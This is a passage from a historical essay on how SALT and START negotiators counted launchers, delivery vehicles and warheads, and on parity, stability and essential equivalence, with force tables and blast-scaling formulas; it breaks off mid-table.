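# Counting Rules and Measures of Parity in US–Soviet Strategic Arms Control, and What an AI Balance Measure Could Reproduce

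## The weapons, the treaties and the problem of comparison

Between 1969 and 1993 the United States and the Soviet Union, and at the end Russia, negotiated limits on their strategic nuclear weapons, meaning those with the range to reach the other's homeland. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) ran through the 1970s, and talks on a Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) followed in the 1980s. Before setting any limit, the negotiators had to agree on a counting rule, which defines which objects count against the limit and how much each one counts. The choice of rule was contentious because the two sides had built their arsenals differently, so arsenals that were equal by one measure could be far from equal by another.

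Officials and analysts outside the talks had a related problem. They needed a balance measure, which is any number or set of numbers used to judge which of two rivals is ahead and by how much. Since 2025, proposals to limit artificial intelligence have raised both problems again, this time for computing chips and model scores.

### The weapons

Each side's strategic force had three kinds of weapon. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based rocket with a range of more than about 3,000 nautical miles. Most ICBMs stood in silos, which are underground shafts hardened against blast. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) sits in a tube in a submarine's hull. A heavy bomber, such as the American B-52 or the Soviet Bear, carries bombs, short-range missiles or cruise missiles (small pilotless aircraft) over intercontinental range. A launcher is the silo, submarine tube or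 mobile vehicle that fires a missile, as distinct from the missile itself. A delivery vehicle is a long-range missile or heavy bomber and counts as one unit whatever it carries.

The warhead is the part that explodes. On a missile, each warhead travels inside its own re-entry vehicle, a shell that protects it as it falls back through the atmosphere, so counting either gives the same number. Early missiles carried a single warhead. In 1970 the United States began to deploy multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads, each aimed at its own target. The Minuteman III, an ICBM, carried three and the Poseidon, an SLBM, about ten. Some other missiles released a cluster of warheads at one target, and American intelligence analysts counted each cluster as one weapon.

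Throw-weight is the useful weight a missile can send to its target: the warheads, the stage that releases them, and any decoys. A missile with more throw-weight can carry more warheads or bigger ones. Analysts express accuracy as circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the target within which half the warheads are expected to fall. Accuracy matters most against silos, where halving the miss distance raises the chance of destroying the target more than doubling the explosive power does. Accuracy therefore determines how well a force can carry out a counterforce attack, which is aimed at the other side's weapons rather than its cities or industry.

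National technical means are a state's own satellites, radars and listening posts, which it uses to check the other side's compliance from outside. According to the State Department's account in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, intensive research had gone into verifying an agreement without access to the other side's territory, and both agreements of 1972 relied on these means. This limited what a treaty could sensibly count. A satellite can photograph a silo, but it cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone, which is one reason the first agreement counted launchers.

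### Two unlike forces

The divergence began in the early 1960s. The first ICBMs on both sides were large, according to the CIA's *US-USSR Offensive Strategic Force Balance* (1976), a secret intelligence report since released. From 1963 the United States expanded its force with the Minuteman, which was much smaller, cheaper and more accurate. The Soviet Union built a comparable missile, but it also built the much bigger SS-9 and deployed it extensively. The analysts said they did not know why. Soviet planners might have wanted to make up for poor accuracy, to offset the large American Titan II missile, or to acquire some ability to destroy silos. American officials therefore had to judge the SS-9 without knowing whether the Soviet Union had built it to compensate for a weakness or to begin developing a threat.

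The two militaries also ran their forces differently. The United States feared a surprise attack, so it kept about half its missile submarines at sea and a large share of its bombers on alert. Soviet commanders apparently expected to have warning, so they normally had no more than 15 percent of their missile submarines on patrol and did not disperse their bombers. In a count of submarine tubes, a boat in port counts the same as one on patrol.

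In November 1978, the United States had 1,054 ICBM launchers, 656 SLBM launchers and 574 heavy bombers, while the Soviet Union had 1,398, 950 and 156 respectively. These figures come from the data the two governments agreed for SALT II, which the Federation of American Scientists (1979) reproduces. Twelve years later, both governments also declared their warheads, under the rules of START I. The totals below come from the Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Russian/Soviet Strategic Nuclear Forces*.

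| September 1990 | US delivery vehicles | US warheads | Soviet delivery vehicles | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 1,000 | 2,450 | 1,398 | 6,612 |
| SLBMs | 672 | 5,760 | 940 | 2,804 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 2,353 | 162 | 855 |
| Total | 2,246 | 10,563 | 2,500 | 10,271 |

The two countries' warhead totals were within 3 percent of each other, but the makeup of their forces was very different. The Soviet Union had 64 percent of its warheads on ICBMs, while the United States had 23 percent on ICBMs and the rest on submarines and bombers. One Soviet missile type, the SS-18, accounted for 3,080 warheads on 308 missiles, more than the entire American ICBM force carried.

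Even the near-equality of the totals is partly a result of the counting rules. The totals are of attributed warheads, the number a treaty assigns to each missile or bomber of a given type, regardless of how many it actually carries. The American total includes 290 B-52s without long-range cruise missiles, counted as one warhead each. In 1976 the CIA had assumed that a B-52 could carry four bombs and six short-range missiles. Counting ten weapons per aircraft instead of one would have added about 2,600 to the American total.

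### Why there was no common unit

By the mid-1970s each side trailed on some measures. The CIA analysts found the Soviet Union ahead in delivery vehicles, missile throw-weight, explosive power (adjusted for the waste in very large weapons) and the area of unprotected targets its force could devastate. They found the United States ahead in missile warheads, with or without bomber weapons included, and in the ability of its missiles to destroy hardened targets. All of these were reasonable measures, so officials on either side who worried about the other's missiles could cite accurate figures.

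Bombers made the comparison harder. The Soviet Union had a wide lead in missile throw-weight from the late 1960s, but the lead shrank to a rough balance when analysts added the weight of bomber weapons. Technical analysis could not settle whether to add them, because the value of a bomber's weapon relative to an ICBM's warhead depends on how its owner means to use it. A bomber needs hours to reach its target, which makes it a poor weapon for a sudden attack on silos, and one successful shot by the defence destroys everything aboard. The delay matters much less for retaliation against cities or industry. The two governments were very unlikely to agree on which use the other intended.

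The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about which weapons to compare. The Soviet Union's allies were its neighbours, but the United States had allies in Western Europe and Japan and kept nuclear-capable aircraft overseas to defend them. Soviet negotiators wanted to include these forward-based systems, while the Americans considered them regional forces.

Analysts responded by using more measures. The Santa Fe Corporation's *Measures and Trends U.S. and U.S.S.R. Strategic Force Effectiveness* (1978), a study for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, examined thirteen, among them delivery vehicles, warheads, throw-weight and the number of ICBM launchers that would survive a first strike. It concluded that "no single measure" could answer every question about the balance. It also warned against reading much into ratios, arguing that a lead of 1,300 delivery vehicles to 1,000 might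 mean little, while the same ratio in the number of targets each side could destroy might mean a good deal.

Several of the thirteen were static measures, which compare forces as they stand before any attack. The survival figures were exchange measures, which compare what each side would have left after a modeled attack. Exchange measures come closer to what a military planner wants to know. But they depend on assumptions about accuracy, reliability and silo strength that the other side has no reason to accept, so treaty negotiators kept to things both governments could count.

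### What a count was for

The most obvious purpose of a ceiling was to stop the other side's force from growing. A later study by the US Congressional Budget Office estimated that, to match a large Soviet expansion beyond SALT-type limits, the United States might have had to add about 867 MX missiles (ICBMs with ten warheads each), 36 Trident submarines, or 270 bombers with 28 weapons each. A ceiling also made defence planning easier. The same study estimated that close to half of a proposed force of 500 small ICBMs would survive the Soviet threat expected under SALT-type restraints, but this estimate depended on Soviet forces staying within those limits.

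Some of the reassurance came from counting together. For SALT II the two governments exchanged figures for every limited category and agreed to update them regularly. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the United States did not rely on the Soviet figures to check compliance. The exchange was useful because it would show that both parties were applying the treaty's definitions in the same way. If they disagreed over what counted as a heavy bomber, for example, the difference would appear in the data before either side accused the other of a violation.

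Negotiators also wrote the rules so that each side could detect cheating by the other. Both sides promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means of verification and not to conceal weapons deliberately. When two weapons looked too much alike, negotiators could also ban one of them. SALT II would have banned the Soviet SS-16 ICBM because it appeared to share components with the SS-20, a shorter-range missile that the treaty did not limit. American officials doubted that they could tell deployments of the two missiles apart.

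An equal number on each side was also easy to defend in a Senate hearing, which mattered because an American president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. The count of delivery vehicles had drawn wide public attention in the "missile gap" argument of the early 1960s, and it did so again during SALT.

These purposes conflicted. Launchers were easy to see and explain, but limiting them did not stop either side from putting more warheads on each missile. In his encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*, the former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff judges that the growth in warheads seriously undercut the value of the SALT limits on offensive weapons.

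### Parity and stability

Parity is equality on whatever measure the parties have chosen, while stability concerns each side's incentives. The glossary in the Congressional Budget Office's *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978) defines strategic stability as a relationship in which neither side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis or sees a need for major new arms programmes to avoid falling behind.

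A calculation shows the difference between the two ideas. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker must spend two warheads to destroy one silo. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 100 destroys 50 missiles and has none left, while the victim still has 50. If every missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can destroy all 100 silos with the 200 warheads on 20 missiles. It keeps 80 missiles with 800 warheads, and the victim has none. The two forces are equal before the attack in both cases, but in the second case whoever fires first wins the exchange, and each side knows that the other can work this out.

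Real forces were less fragile than this. Missiles fail, explosions over one silo can destroy warheads that arrive later, and neither side could expect to find the other's submarines at sea. But the calculation is worse for the side with more of its warheads in silos. The Congressional Budget Office pointed out that the Soviet Union might be especially sensitive to an American counterforce threat because it depended more on ICBMs, and that in a serious crisis its leaders might feel strong pressure to fire their missiles before they lost them. By this argument, an American programme that restored parity on some measure could leave both countries less safe.

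The Russian arms control specialist Alexei Arbatov (2022), in *Updating the concept of strategic stability*, dates the concept to the late 1980s, when it replaced the "amorphous and subjective" SALT principle of "equality and equal security". Carter and Brezhnev had already used the phrase "strategic stability" in 1979, alongside equality and equal security, in the statement of principles that accompanied SALT II. The two governments attached a meaning to it only later. In the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library's *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* (1990), they committed to seeking agreements that would improve the survivability of forces and "remove incentives for a nuclear first strike".

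Many scholars hold that stability was the basis of strategic arms control from the beginning, and that American policymakers took the idea from the theorists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, questions that account. The record of the 1970s gives some support to these doubts, since SALT I did not limit MIRVs, the development that makes striking first advantageous in the calculation above.

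### The agreements

- SALT I Interim Agreement, May 1972. The unit was the launcher: the two sides froze their ICBM and SLBM launchers and left bombers out. It was a five-year agreement, which took effect in October 1972 and ran out in October 1977.

- Vladivostok accord, November 1974. The unit was the delivery vehicle, now with heavy bombers included, at 2,400 for each side, of which 1,320 could be MIRVed systems. President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev recorded it in an aide-mémoire as a framework for SALT II. It was never a treaty.

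- SALT II, June 1979. The units were ICBM and SLBM launchers, heavy bombers and air-launched ballistic missiles, 2,400 in all and later 2,250, with lower ceilings inside that total for MIRVed systems. President Carter asked the Senate to delay its consideration after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the United States never ratified it. Both governments said they would observe it anyway, until President Reagan abandoned that policy in May 1986.

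- START I, July 1991. This treaty had two main units, 1,600 deployed delivery vehicles and 6,000 attributed warheads. As the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance* records, it entered into force in December 1994 and expired in December 2009.

- START II, January 1993. The unit was again the attributed warhead. The text in Interkomitet's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* gives a first-phase ceiling of between 3,800 and 4,250. It never entered into force.

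- New START, April 2010. The main unit was the deployed warhead, with a ceiling of 1,550. For missiles the parties counted the re-entry vehicles actually aboard, but each bomber counted as one. Separate ceilings covered 700 deployed delivery vehicles and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the treaty entered into force in February 2011 and Russia suspended its implementation in February 2023. It expired on 5 February 2026, when, as Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reported, the United States had not answered a Russian offer to keep observing its central limits informally. In late September a Kremlin spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

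## SALT I: counting launchers

American officials had chosen the launcher as the unit to limit years before President Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement in Moscow on 26 May 1972. In 1967 and 1968 the Johnson administration told Moscow that a limit should apply to launchers because that would simplify verification, for which the United States would rely as far as it could on national technical means.

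### Why launchers

The fullest account of the American reasoning is in Smith's *NSSM-28 Report* (1969), an interagency study of what the United States might propose. Gerard Smith, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and later led the American delegation, sent it to the White House six months before the talks opened. The *NSSM-28 Report* gives two reasons for limiting launchers rather than missiles. The first is that satellites could check the number of launchers, whereas missiles "cannot be counted accurately". The second is that a country's striking power depended more on its launchers than on its missiles, presumably because a missile in storage is useless until a launcher is free.

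The second reason is a little weaker than it looks. According to *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1945-1996* (Norris and Cochran, 1997), the Soviet military kept spare missiles and apparently practised reloading some silos, but was unlikely to manage this during a nuclear war.

American officials expected the Soviet government to refuse any inspection on its territory, so they judged each possible unit of counting by what they could see from outside the country. They were highly confident they could count fixed ICBM launchers, submarines and their launch tubes. But they expected to notice mobile ICBMs only after the Soviet Union had deployed between 100 and 300 of them.

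MIRVs were harder still to monitor. American sensors would probably detect the flight tests of a MIRVed ICBM at least a year before it entered service, but they had only an even chance of detecting the development of a MIRVed SLBM. Once either missile was in service, the United States could not see whether a given launcher held one. The American Minuteman III, for example, fitted into existing Minuteman silos after some work on the inside. A launcher count therefore missed the extra warheads on MIRVed missiles, but it could also include missiles with no warhead. Norris and Cochran note that ten Minuteman II missiles carried a radio transmitter for broadcasting launch orders instead of a warhead, and each of their silos still counted as one launcher.

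The wording of the agreement made compliance easier to check. Its first article, as reproduced in *SALT I Text*, forbids either side to start building additional fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, but sets no number for ICBMs. An analyst could prove a violation by finding one new silo under construction, and the two governments did not have to agree on how many already existed.

The same logic favoured a complete ban on mobile ICBMs, since a single sighting would prove a breach. The Americans proposed such a ban but withdrew the proposal on 20 May 1972, declaring that they would regard any deployment of mobile ICBMs as inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. The Soviet Union did not accept this declaration as an obligation.

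The agreement also had to keep the units it counted visible and roughly constant. The parties agreed not to enlarge silos by more than 10 to 15 percent when modernizing them. They also promised not to conceal weapons, though this did not require either side to change its existing construction practices. Smith told the Soviet delegation that the United States attached particular importance to applying this promise to the sites where submarines were fitted out and berthed. Submarines kept under a roof at those sites would have been much harder to count.

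### The ceilings and the exchange rule

Secretary of State William Rogers set out the numbers in his letter submitting the agreement to Nixon, State Department (1972).

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, in service or under construction | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| SLBM launchers before any exchange | 656 | 740 |
| SLBM launchers after the maximum exchange | 710 | 950 |
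| Modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

The Soviet ICBM figure is an American estimate. Either side could exceed its lower SLBM figure if, for each extra launch tube, it dismantled one launcher on an older submarine or one ICBM launcher of a type first deployed before 1964.

The old ICBMs on the US side were its 54 Titan IIs. If the United States gave them all up, it would have 1,000 ICBM launchers and could have 710 submarine tubes, so the total would stay at 1,710. Its submarines carried 16 tubes each, so the 54 additional tubes were enough for three more boats, with six tubes left over, which explains the rise from 41 submarines to 44.

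The Soviet Union could add 210 submarine launch tubes, going from 740 to 950. If it gave up only ICBM launchers in exchange, its ICBM launchers would fall from 1,618 to 1,408 and its total would stay at about 2,358. The ICBM launchers it could trade were for the SS-7 and SS-8, two early missiles. Norris and Cochran put the number of these launchers at 220 at their peak in 1965, including 142 at "soft" sites, which had little protection against blast.

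The exchange was therefore one for one in launchers but very uneven in military value, because the Soviet Union could replace an exposed, ageing missile with a new one hidden at sea. The United States had some reason to welcome the exchange. American officials considered the old missiles most useful for a first strike, because they were large and unlikely to survive an attack.

The timing of the exchange depended on events that outsiders could observe. A country had to start dismantling old launchers by the day the replacement submarine began its sea trials, so the Soviet Union had to start by the time the submarine with its 741st launch tube went to sea.

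The word "freeze" is misleading for the Soviet submarine force because the base figure of 740 tubes included those on boats still under construction. The Soviet Union had only about 500 tubes in service at the end of 1972.

The two governments agreed on the ceilings but not on why the Soviet one was higher. On 17 May the Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semenov stated that the United States and its NATO allies together had up to 50 modern missile submarines with 800 tubes, and that the higher Soviet number only partly made up for the imbalance. He claimed a right to more Soviet submarines if the allies built more. Smith rejected this reasoning on 24 May and again on the day of signature.

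### Why Washington accepted fewer launchers

The Soviet total was 38 percent higher than the American one, and objections in the Senate to this inequality shaped the next round of talks. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), written for Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, by his office, had set out the administration's defence. It argued that critics should compare the agreement with the situation the United States would face without one, not with an ideal agreement.

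On their account, the United States was giving up nothing. It had no plans for more silos, and even if it sped up work as much as possible, its next missile submarine would not be ready before 1978. The Soviet Union was building eight or nine submarines a year and, without the agreement, could have had 80 to 85 modern boats with more than 1,000 missile tubes within five years. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council*, Nixon asked his advisers early in 1973 whether the United States should be doing anything that it was not doing because of the agreement. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said no.

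It is less clear how much the Soviet Union gave up. According to the State Department's history on Atomic Archive, it was deploying some 200 ICBMs a year during the talks. But the yearly tables in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1946-1987*, by Norris, Arkin and Cochran, show net additions of 308 launchers in 1970, 150 in 1971 and 36 in 1972, so the silo programme seems to have been nearly finished when Brezhnev signed. Kissinger's aides acknowledged this possibility, and pointed out that the Soviet Union now could not change its mind for five years without breaking the agreement.

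The agreement did not count warheads or bombers, where the United States had the advantage. MIRVs were going to raise the Minuteman force from about 1,100 warheads to about 2,100, and the submarine force was also getting them. The aides also counted about 450 B-52s against 190 Soviet heavy bombers. The agreement omitted bombers largely because of the dispute over forward-based systems. Kissinger told the 1973 meeting that the United States had accepted Soviet "quantitative advantages" in return for its own qualitative advantage. He added that even with bombers included, the Soviet Union led by about 2,500 to 2,260.

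This was a reasonable trade in 1972, but the agreement froze launcher numbers without protecting the American lead in MIRVs, which would last only as long as Soviet technology lagged behind. The aides expected critics to point this out. Their answer was that American programmes would mature at about the time the agreement came up for review.

The critics were right about MIRVs. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) dates the first Soviet MIRVed missile deployment to 1974, after which the Soviet Union added about 500 ICBM warheads a year. Tables by Norris and colleagues show the Soviet Union passing the United States in ICBM warheads in 1977, the year the agreement expired.

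### Warheads under the freeze

The same tables show what happened to missile forces as a whole. The sums below combine ICBMs and SLBMs and leave out bombers.

| End of year | US launchers | US warheads | Soviet launchers | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 1,710 | 1,700 | 1,274 | 1,247 |
| 1972 | 1,710 | 4,028 | 2,050 | 2,005 |
| 1975 | 1,710 | 6,112 | 2,358 | 2,649 |
| 1977 | 1,710 | 6,976 | 2,405 | 3,674 |
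| 1979 | 1,710 | 7,232 | 2,391 | 6,003 |

Between 1972 and 1979 the United States added no missile launchers but increased its missile warheads by 80 percent. The Soviet Union increased its launchers by 17 percent, with all of the increase on submarines, and tripled its missile warheads. In 1969 a count of launchers was nearly the same as a count of independently aimed warheads. In 1979 there were on average more than four warheads per American launcher and two and a half per Soviet launcher. This ratio also varied widely within each force, so the launcher total was a poor measure of what either side could hit.

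These are estimates, and the Soviet ones are probably too high. Neither Norris and his colleagues nor US intelligence knew how many warheads each Soviet MIRVed missile carried, so the tables assume either the number it could carry or the number in the SALT limits. The US Defense Department's public figures, which include bomber weapons, are lower for both countries: 5,700 American and 2,500 Soviet warheads in mid-1972, and 9,200 and 5,000 at the start of 1979. They show the same pattern: American warheads rose by 61 percent and Soviet warheads doubled. More than half of the Soviet growth in the table came after the agreement expired, although the Soviet Union did not resume building up its ICBM launchers in those years.

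### Whether the limit caused the MIRVs

The OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, an official Pentagon history, reports critics' charge that the SALT agreements "exacerbated" the arms race because they set no limit on MIRVs and expressly allowed modernization. The charge is plausible, because a government that wants more warheads but may not build more launchers has to put more warheads on each missile.

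The American record does not support this. The United States began flight-testing MIRVs in August 1968. By May 1969 it planned to put them on 514 Minuteman missiles and in 31 submarines. The first Minuteman III went on alert in August 1970 and the first Poseidon submarine went on patrol in March 1971. About 42 percent of the growth in American missile warheads between 1969 and 1979 had happened by the end of 1972, when the agreement was a few months old. The ceiling was not holding back American launcher numbers either, because they had not risen since 1967.

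The United States also passed up increases that SALT I allowed, which counts against the charge that a launcher limit by itself pushes a country into whatever the limit leaves out. It stopped at 550 Minuteman IIIs in 1975, only slightly above the 1969 plan, and kept 450 Minuteman IIs with one warhead each. The agreement permitted converting those 450 missiles, which would have added nearly 1,000 warheads, and Kissinger's aides had named the conversion as a first response to Soviet MIRVs. The agreement didn't count bombers either, yet the American bomber force shrank from 457 aircraft to 376 between 1972 and 1979, while its weapons stayed at about 3,570.

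The Soviet case is harder to judge because Soviet MIRVs came after the agreement. At the 1973 meeting, James Schlesinger, then director of the CIA, reported that the Soviet Union had not yet tested a MIRV. But it had been testing an SS-9 with three warheads that could not be aimed independently since August 1968, and by early 1973 it was flight-testing three new ICBMs, one of which it had first tested before the agreement. These missiles must have been in development well before May 1972. The freeze may still have affected how many warheads the Soviet Union later put on them, since it could no longer add silos, but the warhead totals don't distinguish that effect from plans it already had.

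The unequal ceilings gave the administration a new argument for its existing MIRV programme. The United States had justified MIRVs mainly as a way to overwhelm the large anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defences it expected the Soviet Union to build. The ABM Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed on the same day as the Interim Agreement, limited each side to 200 interceptors. Officials who favoured a MIRV ban had argued in 1969 that the United States would not need MIRVs for deterrence if a treaty kept defences that low. The conversions went ahead anyway, which the programme's age does not explain. By then the administration was citing its MIRVs as compensation for the Soviet lead in launchers.

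A stronger criticism is that the negotiators left MIRV testing alone. The difficulty of seeing inside a nose cone explains why they did not count warheads, but American sensors could detect most flight tests. In 1969, when the United States had flown 14 of its 52 planned tests, some officials wanted to ban MIRV tests while a ban could still work. Their opponents doubted that the United States could verify a ban, and a minority view held that a country could develop MIRVs without detectable tests, at greater cost and risk. In *SALT Treaties* Garthoff partly blames the delay of the talks from 1968 to 1969, caused by the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia. The United States proved its MIRVs in 1969, five years ahead of the Soviet Union.

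During the talks, the Americans proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs. The Soviets proposed a ban on producing and deploying them, but refused the inspections that a production ban would have required. Each proposal suited the side that made it. A test ban would have stopped the Soviet Union before it had a working MIRV, while the Soviet proposal would have allowed the Soviet Union to catch up on testing.

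The Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Nixon and Arms Control* records that Nixon and Kissinger had already turned down a complete ban on MIRV testing and deployment, so the Soviet rejection that Kissinger's aides blamed for the failure was at best a partial explanation. At the 1973 meeting, Kissinger recalled that Nixon had rejected limits on the American programme four years earlier, and called this "a very wise decision". He then warned that the United States had perhaps a year and a half to get control of Soviet MIRVs, because an agreement would be impossible to verify once testing began. The Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVed missile the following year, and the SALT II negotiators had to find a way to count missiles whose warheads they could not see.

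## Equal ceilings and essential equivalence

Congress approved the Interim Agreement in September 1972 but asked the president not to bring back another agreement with unequal ceilings. From then on, American negotiators needed equal ceilings, and the Pentagon needed a way to judge the many things those ceilings didn't cover.

### The Jackson amendment

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who favoured strong defences and distrusted détente, could not stop the agreement, which only two senators opposed. Instead he attached an amendment to the resolution approving it. The amendment "urges and requests" the president to seek a future treaty that would not set a lower ceiling for American intercontinental forces than for Soviet ones. The Senate adopted it by 56 votes to 35 on 11 September. Nixon's administration backed the amendment, and a Baltimore Sun editorial reprinted in the Congressional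 Record (1972) described that support as an effort to mollify hardline critics.

Neither the amendment nor Jackson made clear what counted as equal levels. On 3 August he asked for the same number of land-based ICBMs and sea-based missiles. Eight days later he wanted equal numbers of launchers with some allowance for throw-weight, which was already disputed as a measure. By 7 September the comparison covered ICBMs, SLBMs and intercontinental bombers. A treaty could easily meet one of these tests and fail another. Michael Krepon, who collects the speeches in Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009), argues that Jackson wanted to strengthen the American position in the next talks and to lay a basis for criticizing whatever they produced.

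Officials came to treat the amendment as an order, although it was only a request. *Inessential Equivalence, Rigid Response, Firing on Warning, and Waste* (Federation of American Scientists, 1975) quotes the budget statement of early 1975, in which the Pentagon told Congress that the law "require[d]" equality with the Soviet Union. The reason was political. SALT II would be a treaty and would need two-thirds of the Senate, and according to the OSD Historical Office, senior officials regarded Jackson as the key figure there. Nixon even let him choose the officer who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the American delegation.

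### The Vladivostok formula

In late 1972 the Verification Panel, an interagency committee that Kissinger chaired, considered three levels for equal ceilings: about 2,200 delivery vehicles, the American total at the time; 2,500, the Soviet total; and 1,500. The Soviet Union would readily accept 2,500, but Kissinger was not sure that Congress would pay for an American build-up to that number. At 2,200 the Soviet Union would have to make all the cuts, and he doubted that it would. Admiral Moorer told him in May 1973 that equal totals, even at 2,500, were much better than an agreement that allowed the Soviet Union more launchers.

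Kissinger was less attached to equal numbers. At breakfast in the Pentagon on 30 August 1974, he asked Schlesinger, by then secretary of defense, about a trade that would give the Soviet Union an edge in total delivery vehicles and the United States an edge in MIRVed ones. Schlesinger rejected the idea, saying that "MIRV's are a lot of crap" if the missiles carrying them lacked accuracy and throw-weight.

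Three months later, at Vladivostok, Ford and Brezhnev agreed on equal ceilings in both categories. Each side could have up to 2,400 delivery vehicles, of which up to 1,320 could be MIRVed. The total covered ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers, but not the American forward-based aircraft. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they also agreed to ban new land-based ICBM launchers and to make the agreement last through 1985.

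The formula met Jackson's demand for equal limits, but partly by setting them high. By the panel's figures, the Soviet Union would have to give up about 100 delivery vehicles, while the United States could add about 200. The MIRV ceiling of 1,320 was looser still. The American programme of 550 Minuteman IIIs and 31 Poseidon submarines with 16 tubes each came to 1,046 missiles, so the United States could finish it and build 274 more. The Soviet Union was only starting to deploy MIRVs and could go from almost none to the full 1,320.

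A treaty draft dated 13 November 1975, attached to the American working paper *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*, lets each side decide the composition of both totals. The Soviet Union could therefore keep most of its total in ICBMs while the United States relied more on submarines and bombers.

The same draft shows that the two governments had agreed on the numbers before they agreed on what to count. The figures 2,400 and 1,320 are settled, but brackets, which mark disputed wording, surround the definition of a heavy bomber and the description of the missiles that would count when a bomber carried them. Both sides accepted that for some bombers the treaty would count the missiles aboard instead of the aircraft. The Americans wanted to apply this only to ballistic missiles, while the Soviets wanted to apply it to any air-to-surface missile with a range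 above 600 kilometres. A B-52 with twenty long-range cruise missiles would therefore have counted as one under the American wording and as twenty under the Soviet wording. Under the Soviet wording, 120 such bombers would have filled the entire American limit of 2,400.

### Essential equivalence

Equal ceilings applied only to what a treaty counted. American officials went through several standards in a decade for comparing the two forces as a whole, and the Congressional Research Service traced those standards in a study from about 1974.

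- Superiority meant a clear lead in both numbers and quality. It was the American standard until about 1964.

- Parity, as officials used the word in the mid-1960s, did not require equal numbers. They considered relative strength meaningless as long as the United States could destroy the essential Soviet urban targets.

- Sufficiency was Nixon's term for a level below which American forces must never fall. His first defense secretary, Melvin Laird, gave it four tests. The United States should be able to retaliate after a surprise attack, give the Soviet Union no incentive to strike first in a crisis, and be able to stop small or accidental attacks. The Soviet Union should also not be able to do considerably more damage to American cities and industry than it would suffer itself. Only this last test compares the two sides, and it does not involve counting weapons.

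- Essential equivalence is a comparison of the two forces, but it allows an advantage on one measure to offset an advantage on another.

Schlesinger gave the last standard its best-known definition in the Department of Defense's annual report to Congress in March 1974. He would tolerate differences between the forces, rather than require "exact symmetry", provided that "they do not all favor one party". He wanted each side to have forces that could survive an attack and retaliate, each to be equally able to threaten the other, and the two offensive forces to look equal. In another part of the report, excerpted as Schlesinger (1974), in *Strategic Forces*, he specified that the United States, the Soviet Union and "third audiences" had to see them as equal.

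Schlesinger's standard is looser than strict numerical equality. The United States could meet it with fewer launchers and more warheads than the Soviet Union, yet fail the test that Jackson set on 3 August 1972. Harold Brown, Carter's secretary of defense, used "essential equivalence" just as loosely, but to describe the existing balance, whereas Schlesinger had used it for a condition the United States must secure. Brown wrote in the Department of Defense report of January 1981 that the balance had moved from overwhelming American superiority to essential equivalence, when the United States had about 9,000 strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 7,000.

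The standard's weakness was that it did not specify how many warheads would make up for a million pounds of throw-weight, so officials who accepted it could still disagree about what it required. Inside the government, officials often used the term to mean something much stricter than Schlesinger's public definition. According to the OSD Historical Office, the negotiating instructions of November 1972 already called for essential equivalence, and also required equality in ICBM numbers and overall throw-weight. In May 1973 the deputy secretary of defense, William Clements, defined essential equivalence as equal totals and equal rights to ICBMs, including the largest ones.

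In 1973 Kissinger asked his colleagues whether by equality they meant equality in first-strike capability, in second-strike capability, in numbers of launchers and re-entry vehicles, or in the ability to destroy the other society. The next year he suggested to Schlesinger a trade that set one advantage against another. This was arguably closer to Schlesinger's published definition than Schlesinger's reply was. Schlesinger would answer that a lead in inaccurate warheads was worth too little to offset anything.

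### The static measures

Four simple static measures dominated the public argument. For each type of missile, let N be the number deployed, w the number of warheads on each, and Y the explosive yield of one warhead in megatons (millions of tons of TNT). Each measure is a sum over all the types in a force:

- Delivery vehicles = sum of N
- Warheads = sum of N × w
- Megatonnage = sum of N × w × Y
- Equivalent megatonnage = sum of N × w × Y^(2/3)

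The power of 2/3 in the last formula comes from how the area devastated by a blast grows with yield. The distance at which an explosion produces a given pressure grows with the cube root of the yield, and the area within that distance grows with the square of the distance. A 20-megaton warhead therefore devastates about 7.4 times as much area as a one-megaton warhead, while twenty separate one-megaton warheads devastate 20 times as much. Ten Poseidon warheads of 0.04 megatons each total only 0.4 megatons, but their equivalent megatonnage is 1.17, compared with 1 for a single one-megaton warhead.

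The table below applies the formulas to the missile forces of about 1974. The Soviet numbers and yields and the American silo numbers come from calculations by Kosta Tsipis, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. *The Quantitative Balance* (Kennedy, 1978) reproduces these calculations. The figure of 320 Poseidons is Kissinger's, from 1973, and the table lists the other American submarine missiles as Polaris A-3s. The American yields are rounded public estimates.

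| Missile | Number | Warheads each | Yield of each (megatons) | Megatons | Equivalent megatons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | 550 | 3 | 0.17 | 280 | 506 |
| Minuteman II | 450 | 1 | 1.2 | 540 | 508 |
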